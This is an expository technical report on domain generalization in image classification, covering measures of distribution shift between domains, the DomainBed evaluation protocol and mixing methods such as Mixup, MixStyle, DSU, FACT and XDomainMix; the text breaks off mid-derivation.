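# Mixing and augmentation methods for distribution shift between training domains, and their combination with invariance training and weight averaging

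## Training domains, distribution shift and how a gap between domains is measured

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources, called domains, and then using it on a domain that supplied no training data. A domain can be a style of picture, a hospital or a camera in a forest. A model that does well on new examples from its training domains often does much worse on other domains, so a system trained on one hospital's scans may fail at another. One family of remedies blends examples from different domains during training. Its advocates argue that blending works because it narrows the gap between domains. Whether they are right depends partly on how the gap is defined, and the usual measures of it can disagree badly.

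The running example is PACS, a collection of 9,991 images that Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, assembled as a harder test than the photo-only collections then in use. The letters stand for photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. All four domains share seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) counts 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. A typical experiment trains on photos, paintings and cartoons and tests on sketches. The model gets no sketches during training, not even unlabelled ones. (With unlabelled ones the problem would be domain adaptation, which is easier.)

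The baseline for every comparison is plain training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools the training images from all domains, ignores which domain each came from, and adjusts the model $f$ to minimize the average error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong prediction. This is a stronger baseline than it looks. Li and colleagues found that plain training of a deep network beat all the earlier purpose-built methods they compared on VLCS, a collection of four photo datasets.

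### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A test domain can differ from the training domains in two ways, and Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, gave both a formula. They assume that some features of an input fix its label in every domain, as the shape of a giraffe does. Other features, such as line style, background or colour, do not. Write $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution, and take only the features $z$ that do not fix the label. Some of these occur in one distribution and never in the other; call that set $S$. The rest occur in both; call that set $T$. Then

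$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features that the other domain lacks. Correlation shift measures how much the link between a shared feature and the label changes between domains, with little weight on features that are rare in either one. Both range from 0 to 1. The shift in PACS is almost entirely diversity shift, with a score of 0.81 against 0.00 for correlation shift. For example, a pencil outline on white paper looks unlike anything in a set of photos, but the label "giraffe" still means the same thing.

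ColoredMNIST, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced, is the opposite case, at 0.00 and 0.55. It is built from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the full construction. The experimenter flips a quarter of the labels at random, then colours each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. The test domain therefore contains no new kind of image, but the relation between colour and label is reversed. A model that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy in every domain, while one that uses only colour scores 80% to 90% in the training domains and 10% in the test domain.

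Ye and colleagues estimate the shift by training a network to tell training data from test data, fitting densities to its features and integrating. The estimates are rough. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from five hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 ± 0.80, although the definition caps the value at 1. The method also needs test data, so researchers can use it to analyse a benchmark but not to guide training for an unseen domain.

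Other papers define these shifts slightly differently. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) separate features that are absent in training from features that are merely rare; here, "diversity shift" covers both. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) relate the type of shift to the benefit of averaging model weights. They use looser definitions, in which diversity shift is any change in the distribution of inputs and correlation shift is any change in the distribution of the label given the input. Under these definitions, ColoredMNIST has both, because a 7 is red 70% of the time in the second training domain and 30% of the time in the test domain. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the basic division between diversity shift and correlation shift.

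### Three measures of a gap

The calculations below compare the measures on the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), where one bit is the digit's shape (low or high) and the other is its colour. They use the training domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and the test domain where it agrees 10% of the time, with low and high digits equally common. Shape and colour then match in 70% of training images and 30% of test images.

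**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)**, whose standard reference is Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, is the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen smooth family shows between two samples. In practice one picks a kernel $k$, a formula that scores how similar two inputs are, and computes

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(X,X')]-2E[k(X,Y)]+E[k(Y,Y')],$$

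where $X$ and $X'$ come from one domain and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other. It is the average similarity inside each domain minus twice the average similarity across them.

The measured gap depends heavily on the kernel. A linear kernel compares only the means of the two domains. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives it as an example of a kernel without the property that makes MMD a true distance; a Gaussian kernel has that property. In the two-bit case, half the images are red and half the digits are high in both domains, so the means coincide and the linear MMD is exactly zero. A Gaussian kernel gives a squared MMD of $0.16(1-a)^2$, where $a$ is the similarity of two inputs that differ in one bit. As the kernel widens, $a$ approaches 1 and the squared MMD approaches zero. An MMD value is therefore hard to interpret unless the kernel and its width are reported.

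MMD also doesn't use the labels. On the real ColoredMNIST images, Ye and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.01 when the link between colour and label reversed completely. It rose to 1.00 when they kept the link unchanged but coloured the test digits blue.

**The H-delta-H divergence** (written $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$) comes from a 2010 paper by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce. The divergence is

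$$d=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|P_p[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-P_q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\right|.$$

The distance $d$ is large when two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ agree in one domain and disagree in the other. If two models label every photo alike but differ on half the sketches, for example, then photos alone don't determine how to label sketches. $d$ is useful because it helps bound test error. A classifier's test error is at most its training-domain error plus $d/2$ plus $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves over the two domains.

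In the two-bit case, with every possible rule allowed, $d$ is 0.8. The best single rule uses shape and errs a quarter of the time in each domain, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The rule "follow the colour" has a training error of 0.1, so the guarantee is that its test error is at most 0.1 + 0.8/2 + 0.5 = 1.0. Its true test error is 0.9, so the guarantee holds, but it is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. The divergence does not depend on labels, so changes in the labelling enter the guarantee through $\lambda$, which cannot be computed without labelled test data. For a neural network, the search over pairs of classifiers needed to compute $d$ is also infeasible, so researchers usually use the next measure instead.

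**The accuracy of a domain classifier** is the most practical of the three measures. The classifier is a second model trained to predict which domain an example came from, and it is scored on examples it has not seen. With two domains of equal size, 50% means it found no difference and 100% means it can always tell them apart. Ye and colleagues proved that the accuracy cannot exceed $\frac12\int\max\{p(x),q(x)\}\,dx$, which is 70% in the two-bit case. Papers often convert the classifier's error $e$ into a "proxy A-distance", $2(1-2e)$. At 70% accuracy this is 0.8, the same as $d$.

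If this classifier receives the label as well as the image, its best accuracy rises to 90%, because colour and label together nearly reveal the domain. Ye and colleagues feed labels to their own network for this reason. Most domain classifiers receive only inputs or features, so they understate correlation shift. Their accuracy also reaches 100% once two domains don't overlap, however far apart the domains are. Finally, they can use any difference between domains, even one that is irrelevant to the task. A watermark on every sketch would produce a perfect score even if it didn't affect whether the model recognizes a horse.

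### Which gap

The same measure can give different answers on the same data, depending on where one applies it.

A network first turns an image into features, a list of numbers, and then classifies the features. Unlike the gap in inputs, the gap in features therefore depends on the network as well as the data. Li and colleagues averaged a pretrained network's features over each domain, converted the averages into probabilities and compared those using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They found a much larger gap in PACS than in VLCS. Their measure uses only each domain's average, so it has the same weakness as the linear kernel. A small feature gap also doesn't show that a network is useful, because a network that maps every image to the same point has a gap of zero but cannot classify anything.

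The gap over all data can differ from the gap within one class. If one domain held mostly dogs and another mostly houses, the overall gap would be wide even if their dogs matched perfectly. Two domains can also match overall but differ within classes, as when one domain's dogs have features like those of another domain's horses. In the two-bit case, a domain classifier reaches at most 70% accuracy over all data but 90% within a single class. DANN, which trains a network's features to make a domain classifier fail, matches the features of all data at once, while its variant C-DANN matches them class by class.

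For mixing, the most important distinction is between the gap among training domains and the gap to the unseen domain. With sketches held out, a researcher can measure and shrink the distances between photos, paintings and cartoons. Test performance depends on the distance from those three to sketches, which can't be measured or reduced directly during training, so some assumption has to connect the two gaps. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats domains as random draws from a wider population and requires every domain to stay close to a common reference, because the problem has no solution without some such restriction. It is a stretch to treat photos and three art styles as random draws from a population.

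### The DomainBed protocol

Most results in this field come from DomainBed, a software testbed with seven image datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced it because papers used different datasets, networks and tuning rules, which made their scores impossible to compare. The last two columns give Ye and colleagues' estimates where available.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
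|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art, cartoon, sketch | 9,991 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| VLCS | four photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 10,729 | 5 | – | – |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 15,588 | 65 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 586,575 | 345 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
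| ColoredMNIST | three strengths of the colour–label link | 70,000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| RotatedMNIST | six rotation angles | 70,000 | 10 | – | – |

Each domain takes a turn as the test domain while the model trains on the others, and the dataset's score is the average over these turns. On PACS, plain training scored 97.8% with photos held out and 79.1% with sketches held out. For every method and test domain, the DomainBed protocol tries 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are choices such as learning rate that are not learned in training. It then repeats the whole study three times with fresh random choices. For all but the digit datasets, it starts from ResNet-50, a network pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and augments the images with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional greyscale. Plain training in DomainBed therefore already includes some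 augmentation, and a mixing method has to improve on that.

Someone still has to pick one model from the 20 without the test data that would settle the choice. DomainBed offers three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* holds back a fifth of each training domain and keeps the model that scores best on it. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* hides each training domain in turn, keeps the settings that do best on the hidden ones, and retrains on everything. This assumes that the test domain is one more draw from the same population.
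- *Test-domain validation* chooses on data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark. They limit it to one look per setting, at the end of training.

The choice of selection rule can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. Averaged over all seven datasets, plain training scored 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% under the three rules, and no method beat it by more than one point under any of them. Most of the drop under the second rule comes from ColoredMNIST, where holding out one of the two training domains leaves only one to learn from. On that dataset's reversed domain, plain training scored 10.0% with training-domain validation and 30.0% with the oracle. Scores from different set-ups are also not directly comparable. Plain training scored 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed but 81.5% in the study by Ye and colleagues, who used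 the smaller ResNet-18.

None of the gap measures shows how hard a shift is. Ye and colleagues warn that this is also true of their own two numbers, which indicate what kind of method may help. Raw accuracy is not a reliable guide either, because it also depends on the number of classes, which is 65 in OfficeHome and seven in PACS. In this report, "large shift" therefore means a large loss of accuracy under plain training. The loss is the score of a model trained inside the test domain minus the score of the same network trained on the other domains. Li and colleagues measured an average loss of 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS, so PACS counts as large and VLCS as moderate. They used AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the loss depends on the network, so such figures should be reported with the network's name. The shift to the reversed domain of ColoredMNIST is very large by this definition.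 A model trained inside that domain could use the reversed link between colour and label to score 90%, which puts the loss at 80 points, although the MMD is only about 0.01.

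## How mixing and augmentation methods work

Plain training measures a model's error only on the training examples. A large network can reduce that error to zero by memorizing them, and its predictions on other inputs are unconstrained. Mixing and augmentation methods address this by training on synthetic examples near the real ones. They differ in what they change and how they label the result.

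### Vicinal risk minimization

The general recipe predates modern deep learning. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replaced each training example with a cloud of points around it and minimized the average error over the clouds:

$$R_{\text{vic}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell(f(x),y_i)\,dP_{x_i}(x).$$

Here $P_{x_i}$ is a distribution of points around example $x_i$, all with the label $y_i$. The simplest choice is a Gaussian of width $\sigma$. With $\sigma=0$, every point is $x_i$ itself, and the method reduces to plain training.

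In linear regression with weights $w$ and squared error, averaging the error over a Gaussian cloud around each input, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, adds exactly $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the ordinary error. This is the penalty on large weights used in ridge regression. Training on invented examples therefore constrains the model, and the shape of the cloud determines the constraint. For example, if a digit's meaning doesn't depend on its position, stretching its cloud along small shifts to the left and right teaches the model to ignore those shifts.

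Chapelle and colleagues tested the idea on small problems with linear classifiers. One task was to tell the digit 1 from other digits after training on 2,000 images. A hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, had an error of 2.94%. A classifier trained on clouds of one fixed width had an error of 2.08%, and giving each example its own width reduced this to 1.96%.

### Mixup

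Choosing a cloud by hand takes knowledge of the data. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, avoided this by stretching each example's cloud towards all the other examples and letting the label change along the way. For two examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$ drawn at random, Mixup computes

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The label $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so a blend of 70% dog and 30% horse has the label 0.7 dog, 0.3 horse. The program pairs each image in a training batch with one from a shuffled copy of the batch, blends each pair and trains on the blends. The network and the loss function do not change.

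The mixing weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric around one half. At $\alpha=1$, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Larger values of $\alpha$ concentrate the weights near one half, while smaller values push them towards 0 and 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the method becomes training without mixing. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found gains for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and underfitting for large values. At $\alpha=0.2$, about two thirds of the blends take at least 90% of their content from one example, so a typical blend looks like a normal photo with another faintly visible over it.

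Mixup reduced one network's error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, from 5.6% to 4.2%. For a ResNet-50 trained for 200 passes through ImageNet, it reduced the error from 23.6% to 22.1%. Both experiments used test data from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether mixup helps on unseen domains.

### Manifold Mixup

Averaging the pixels of two photos produces a double exposure, which no camera would normally take. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, moved the blending into the network, where features are closer to meaningful properties. Each training step goes as follows:

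1. Pick a layer $k$ at random from a chosen set of layers.
2. Run two batches of images through the network up to that layer, giving features $g_k(x)$ and $g_k(x')$.
3. Blend the features and the labels with the same weight $\lambda$.
4. Run the blended features through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss and update the whole network, including the layers before $k$.

If the set contains only the input layer, the method is ordinary Mixup. Pixels are fixed, but the fifth step lets the early layers learn to rearrange the features so that blends become easy to label. Verma and colleagues showed that the features of each class then vary in fewer directions. On MNIST, the variation outside each class's main direction (the sum of all singular values except the largest) was 78.67 under plain training, 66.89 with Mixup and 40.98 with Manifold Mixup. On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 4.83% to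 3.82% with Mixup and to 2.95% with Manifold Mixup.

Feature mixing of this kind is still in use. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari and Guo, 2025) trains on one domain and a written description of the target, such as night-time driving in snow. It encodes the description with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared feature space, and shifts the training images' features towards the encoded description. It then blends the shifted features of one image with the original features of another, and blends their labels in the same proportion. *FIXED* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) mixes features that a separate objective has already made similar across domains.

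### Inter-domain Mixup

Mixup ignores domain labels, but on pooled data it often mixes examples from different domains. On PACS with sketches held out, about 66% of random training pairs come from two different domains. Inter-domain Mixup deliberately pairs examples from different domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's implementation in DomainBed draws random pairs of domains, takes an example from each, and blends inputs and labels by the Mixup formula. Most of these pairs also differ in class, as six in seven would with seven equally common classes.

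Wang, Li and Kot (2020), in *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup*, also tried blending one example from every training domain at once:

$$\tilde{x}=\sum_q \lambda_q x^q,\qquad \tilde{y}=\sum_q \lambda_q y^q,\qquad \lambda_q=\frac{e^{u_q}}{\sum_r e^{u_r}},$$

where each $u_q$ is a random number between 0 and $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ all domains get equal weight, and larger values let one domain dominate. They trained a ResNet-18 on six image collections with different classes, froze its features and fitted a simple classifier to each of four new collections. Average accuracy was 40.3% after plain training, 43.0% with two-domain blends and 44.3% with blends of all six. This is an easier problem than the one in PACS, because the new collections supply labelled images for the final classifier.

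These methods require knowing which domain each example came from, but they don't separate the domain's style from the object. Other rules, such as LISA's, restrict which examples can be paired.

### MixStyle

MixStyle tries to separate an image's style from its content. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) builds on a finding from style transfer, the technique that redraws a photo in the manner of a painting. A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. The mean and standard deviation of each channel carry much of the image's style, such as its colour and texture, while the arrangement of values within the channel carries more of the content. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the means and standard deviations from an early layer of a ResNet-18,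 the four PACS domains formed clearly separate clusters.

For an image with features $x$ and a partner with features $\tilde{x}$, MixStyle computes for each channel

$$\gamma=\lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(\tilde{x}),\qquad \beta=\lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(\tilde{x}),$$

$$\text{MixStyle}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ is the channel's mean over all positions and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The fraction strips the image's own style from the channel, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ put a blended style in its place. The image keeps its label.

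#### A worked example

Suppose one channel has only four positions. A photo of a dog gives the values $a=(2,2,6,6)$, with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. A cartoon of a horse gives $b=(20,8,20,8)$, with mean 14 and standard deviation 6. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation leaves the pattern $(-1,-1,1,1)$ for the dog and $(1,-1,1,-1)$ for the horse. The mixing weight is 0.75 for the dog.

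Mixing these features directly, as Mixup does with inputs, gives

$$0.75\,a+0.25\,b=(6.5,\;3.5,\;9.5,\;6.5),$$

with the label 0.75 dog, 0.25 horse. The mean is now 6.5. The pattern has changed as well, to roughly $(0,-1.4,1.4,0)$, which belongs to neither animal.

MixStyle blends the two means to $0.75\times4+0.25\times14=6.5$ and the two standard deviations to $0.75\times2+0.25\times6=3$. It then applies them to the dog's pattern:

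$$6.5+3\times(-1,-1,1,1)=(3.5,\;3.5,\;9.5,\;9.5).$$

The label and the pattern are both still dog. Both methods moved the mean by the same amount, so Mixup changes style too. Mixup also changes content, so it has to change the label.

#### Settings and results

One version of MixStyle uses domain labels to pair each image with a partner from another domain, and the other picks partners by shuffling the batch at random. Zhou and colleagues apply MixStyle in half of the training passes and remove it for testing. They use $\alpha=0.1$, which puts about 81% of the mixing weights within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. So when MixStyle is applied, it usually either leaves an image's style nearly unchanged or replaces almost all of it with the partner's.

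With a ResNet-18 on PACS, average accuracy was 79.5% for plain training, 82.8% for MixStyle with random shuffling and 83.7% with domain labels. Mixup scored 78.5% and Manifold Mixup 76.2%, both below plain training. The difference was large on sketches, where MixStyle with domain labels reached 75.9%, compared with 69.2% for plain training and 66.6% for Mixup. These results fit the idea that PACS domains differ mainly in style. But the comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, because Zhou and colleagues used the settings recommended in those methods' original papers, mostly for ordinary image classification.

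### DSU: noise instead of a partner

A blended style always lies between two styles that are already in the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, objected that this limits both the direction and the size of the change, while an unseen domain may differ in any direction. Their method, DSU, adds random noise to each channel's statistics:

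$$\beta=\mu(x)+\epsilon_\mu\Sigma_\mu,\qquad \gamma=\sigma(x)+\epsilon_\sigma\Sigma_\sigma.$$

$\Sigma_\mu$ is the standard deviation of the channel's mean across the images in the batch, and $\Sigma_\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the channel's standard deviation across those images. Both $\epsilon$ terms are drawn from a standard Gaussian. Channels whose statistics vary more between images therefore get more noise. As in MixStyle, the new statistics replace the old ones, and the pattern and label stay the same. DSU doesn't need domain labels or a partner image.

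If the batch contains only the dog and the horse from the example, $\Sigma_\mu$ is 5 and $\Sigma_\sigma$ is 2. Drawing 0.5 for both noise terms moves the dog's mean to 6.5 and its standard deviation to 3, the same values MixStyle gave. Drawing −0.5 for the mean would move it to 1.5, which MixStyle could not reach because it lies outside the range between the two images. The formula can also make the standard deviation negative, which inverts the pattern. In this small batch, that happens to the dog whenever $\epsilon_\sigma$ is below −1, about 16% of the time.

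On PACS with a ResNet-18, DSU scored 84.1%, compared with 82.8% for MixStyle without domain labels and 79.0% for plain training. Accuracy on photos fell from 96.4% with plain training to 95.8% with DSU. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that plain training preserves more of what the network learned from ImageNet, which also consists of photos.

Neither MixStyle nor DSU keeps its lead over plain training under the DomainBed protocol. *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) combines published scores with its own runs, all using a ResNet-50. On PACS, plain training and DSU both scored 85.5% and MixStyle 85.2%. On TerraIncognita, the wildlife-camera dataset, plain training scored 46.1%, MixStyle 44.0% and DSU 41.5%. On DomainNet, MixStyle scored 34.0%, against 43.8% for plain training. Part of the reason may be that DomainBed's standard augmentation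 already alters style. Wildlife cameras may also differ more in background and viewpoint than in properties a channel's mean can capture.

### Mixing Fourier amplitudes (FACT)

Another way to separate style from content is to apply the Fourier transform to the image itself. The transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a picture of a house. The house is easy to recognize when the picture is rebuilt from its phases alone, with all amplitudes constant, but hard to identify when it is rebuilt from its amplitudes alone.

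Their method, FACT, mixes only the amplitudes $\mathcal{A}$ of two images:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}(x)=(1-\lambda)\mathcal{A}(x)+\lambda\mathcal{A}(x'),$$

with $\lambda$ drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\eta$. It combines the result with the original phases of $x$, transforms back to pixels and keeps the label of $x$. The partner $x'$ can come from any training domain, so the mixing doesn't require domain labels. Xu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1.0 for PACS but only 0.2 for OfficeHome.

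Mixing amplitudes in FACT changes the mean and standard deviation of an image's pixels, because the zero-frequency amplitude determines the image's average brightness and the other amplitudes together determine its contrast. MixStyle changes the same two statistics in each feature channel. FACT also changes the balance between coarse and fine detail, which MixStyle preserves within each channel.

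FACT combines mixing with a second copy of the network, called the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the trained network's weights. An extra loss term pushes the trained network's predictions on an altered image towards the teacher's predictions on the original, and its predictions on the original towards the teacher's on the altered image. The full method raised average accuracy on Digits-DG, a set of four digit collections, from 73.7% to 81.5%.

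*Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) tests FACT without its teacher term, leaving only amplitude mixing. This version scored lower on average than full FACT, though slightly higher on VLCS and TerraIncognita. Neither version improved much on plain training. FACT's good results in its own paper are therefore weak evidence that amplitude mixing itself helps.

### Mixing only the features that reveal the domain (XDomainMix)

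MixStyle, DSU and FACT all fix in advance which numbers count as style. XDomainMix, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, estimates it for every image. It trains a second classifier to predict the domain from the same features. It then scores each feature twice, multiplying the feature's value by its effect on the score of the correct class and by its effect on the score of the correct domain. Two thresholds sort the features into four groups:

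- features that matter for both class and domain;
- features that matter for the class only;
- features that matter for the domain only;
- features that matter for neither.

In a photo of a dog, the look of real fur might matter for both class and domain, the shape of the ears only for class, and the lighting only for domain. XDomainMix blends the fur features with the corresponding group of features from a dog in another domain, such as a cartoon. It blends the lighting features with those from a different class in another domain, such as a painted house. Each blend has its own mixing weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ear features, the remaining features and the label stay the same. With a probability of 20%, the method drops the features that matter for both class and domain, so that the classifier can't depend on them.

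The sorting is less precise than this example suggests. The class threshold is the median, so half of the features always count as class features. The domain threshold cycles during training, so the share of features that count as domain features varies between 10% and 50%. The scores also depend on a domain classifier that must adapt as the network changes. Liu and colleagues therefore start mixing in DomainBed only after 3,000 training steps, out of 5,000 for most datasets.

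Under the DomainBed protocol, XDomainMix scored 86.4% on PACS against 85.5% for plain training, 48.2% against 46.1% on TerraIncognita, and 44.0% against 43.8% on DomainNet. The DomainNet difference is no larger than the reported spread of XDomainMix's runs. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides the gain was much bigger, 80.9% against 70.3%, but plain training varied by 6.4 points between runs.

*Mix and Reason* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to pixels. It locates the object with maps of the regions that drive class and domain predictions, then replaces the background with a blurred patch from another domain and keeps the object's label. All these methods recombine existing data, whereas some newer methods generate entirely new images with diffusion models.

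| Method | What changes | What stays | Label | Domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | pixels of two examples, blended | nothing in the image | blended | not needed |
| Manifold Mixup | features of two examples at a random layer, blended | the input images | blended | not needed |
| Inter-domain Mixup | pixels of examples from randomly chosen domains, blended | nothing in the image | blended | needed |
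| MixStyle | channel means and standard deviations, blended with a partner's | pattern within each channel | kept | optional |
| DSU | channel means and standard deviations, with random noise | pattern within each channel | kept | not needed |
| FACT | Fourier amplitudes, blended with a partner's | Fourier phases | kept | not needed |
| XDomainMix | features that help to predict the domain, blended or dropped | features that do not | kept | needed |

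### Label conflict

Mixup assumes that an equal blend of two images should be labelled half one class and half the other, which is sometimes wrong. In *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) blended handwritten 1s with 5s and obtained images that look like an 8. Mixup labels such an image half 1 and half 5, while real 8s in the training set that look the same are labelled 8. Guo et al. called this conflict "manifold intrusion", where the manifold is the set of all valid images. No model can satisfy both labels, so the conflict causes underfitting.

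A blend of two examples can also land close to other examples of one of their classes. Verma and colleagues draw a case in which the midpoint between a red and a blue example lies next to another blue example. Mixup labels this midpoint 50% blue, but a different pair gives a blend at the same point labeled 95% blue. Manifold Mixup can resolve this conflict by moving the features until the two labels agree, but Mixup on pixels cannot, because the pixels are fixed.

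Differences between domains make this second kind of conflict more likely. In the worked example, the horse cartoon's values vary three times as much as the dog photo's. If the dog has a weight of 0.75, its pattern has strength $0.75\times2=1.5$ in the blend and the horse's has strength $0.25\times6=1.5$, so the two animals are equally visible but the label is 75% dog. At equal weights, the label is half dog and half horse, but the horse's pattern is three times as strong. Any pair of domains with different contrast has this problem. MixStyle avoids it because it never mixes in the partner's pattern.

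In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of conflicting labels with three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the outer two in class A and the middle one in class B. The midpoint of the outer points coincides with the middle point but gets the label A. A small network trained on blends of these points still classified the middle point correctly at $\alpha=1$, giving it a 16% probability of being A. That probability rose to 60% at $\alpha=32$ and 65% at $\alpha=128$, where more of the blends fall near the middle. They also proved that, on a finite dataset, an ideal Mixup classifier labels every training point correctly and varies smoothly there, as long as no point lies on a line between two others when at least one of those two belongs to a different class from it.

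Real photos seem to come close to meeting that condition. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\alpha=1024$, which makes nearly every blend half and half. Its accuracy on the original training images stayed within 1% of that from plain training. Conflicts are more likely in data with few dimensions, where a blend has less room to miss the other classes. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, found that Mixup lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points on five small tabular datasets, and by more than 30 points on an artificial dataset of two circles. They attribute some of these losses to the blended labels, which can put the class boundary in a poor place even when no blend lands on another class. None of these experiments mixed across domains, so the rate of conflict between, say, photos and sketches is still unknown.

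One remedy, from Guo and colleagues, is to train an extra network to learn which mixing weights are safe for each pair. Sohn and colleagues keep every blend but relabel it, using a model of how each class is distributed to estimate which class the blend most resembles. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, attribute the problem to pairs that lie far apart and give them less weight in the loss, or none. This remedy suits data from one domain better than data from several. A photo and a sketch of the same dog are far apart in pixels, so a rule against distant pairs would remove many of the cross-domain blends that inter-domain Mixup is meant to create.

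Keeping the original label avoids this conflict only if mixing leaves the image's content unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues removed label blending from Mixup and also drew the mixing weights uniformly, accuracy on PACS fell from 78.5% to 77.3%. MixStyle has the same weakness at deeper layers, where a channel's mean can reflect content, such as how strongly dog features appear in the image. Applying MixStyle after the first three of ResNet-18's four blocks gave 82.8% accuracy. Also applying it after the fourth cut accuracy to 75.6%, almost four points below plain training.

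## The argument that mixing narrows the gap between domains

Papers on mixing often explain its benefits by saying that blends bring the domains closer together. They rarely write the argument out in full. It needs five premises:

1. Blending pulls training inputs toward a common mean.
2. The domains therefore overlap more in the training stream, the sequence of blended examples that the network learns from.
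3. A network trained on that stream gives features that depend less on the domain, even for inputs that nobody has blended.
4. The unseen domain lies near the blends.
5. The network therefore makes fewer errors on the unseen domain.

Blending pulls the training data closer together and usually makes domains harder to tell apart. Most of the argument's problems start with its third premise, because nobody blends the test inputs.

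### What blending does to the training data

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved that Mixup is exactly equivalent to plain training on altered examples. Credit each blend to whichever of its two examples has the larger weight, and call that weight $\theta$. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of $\theta$, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of all training inputs and labels. Mixup then replaces each example $(x_i,y_i)$ with

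$$\bar x+\bar\theta(x_i-\bar x)+\delta_i,\qquad \bar y+\bar\theta(y_i-\bar y)+\varepsilon_i.$$

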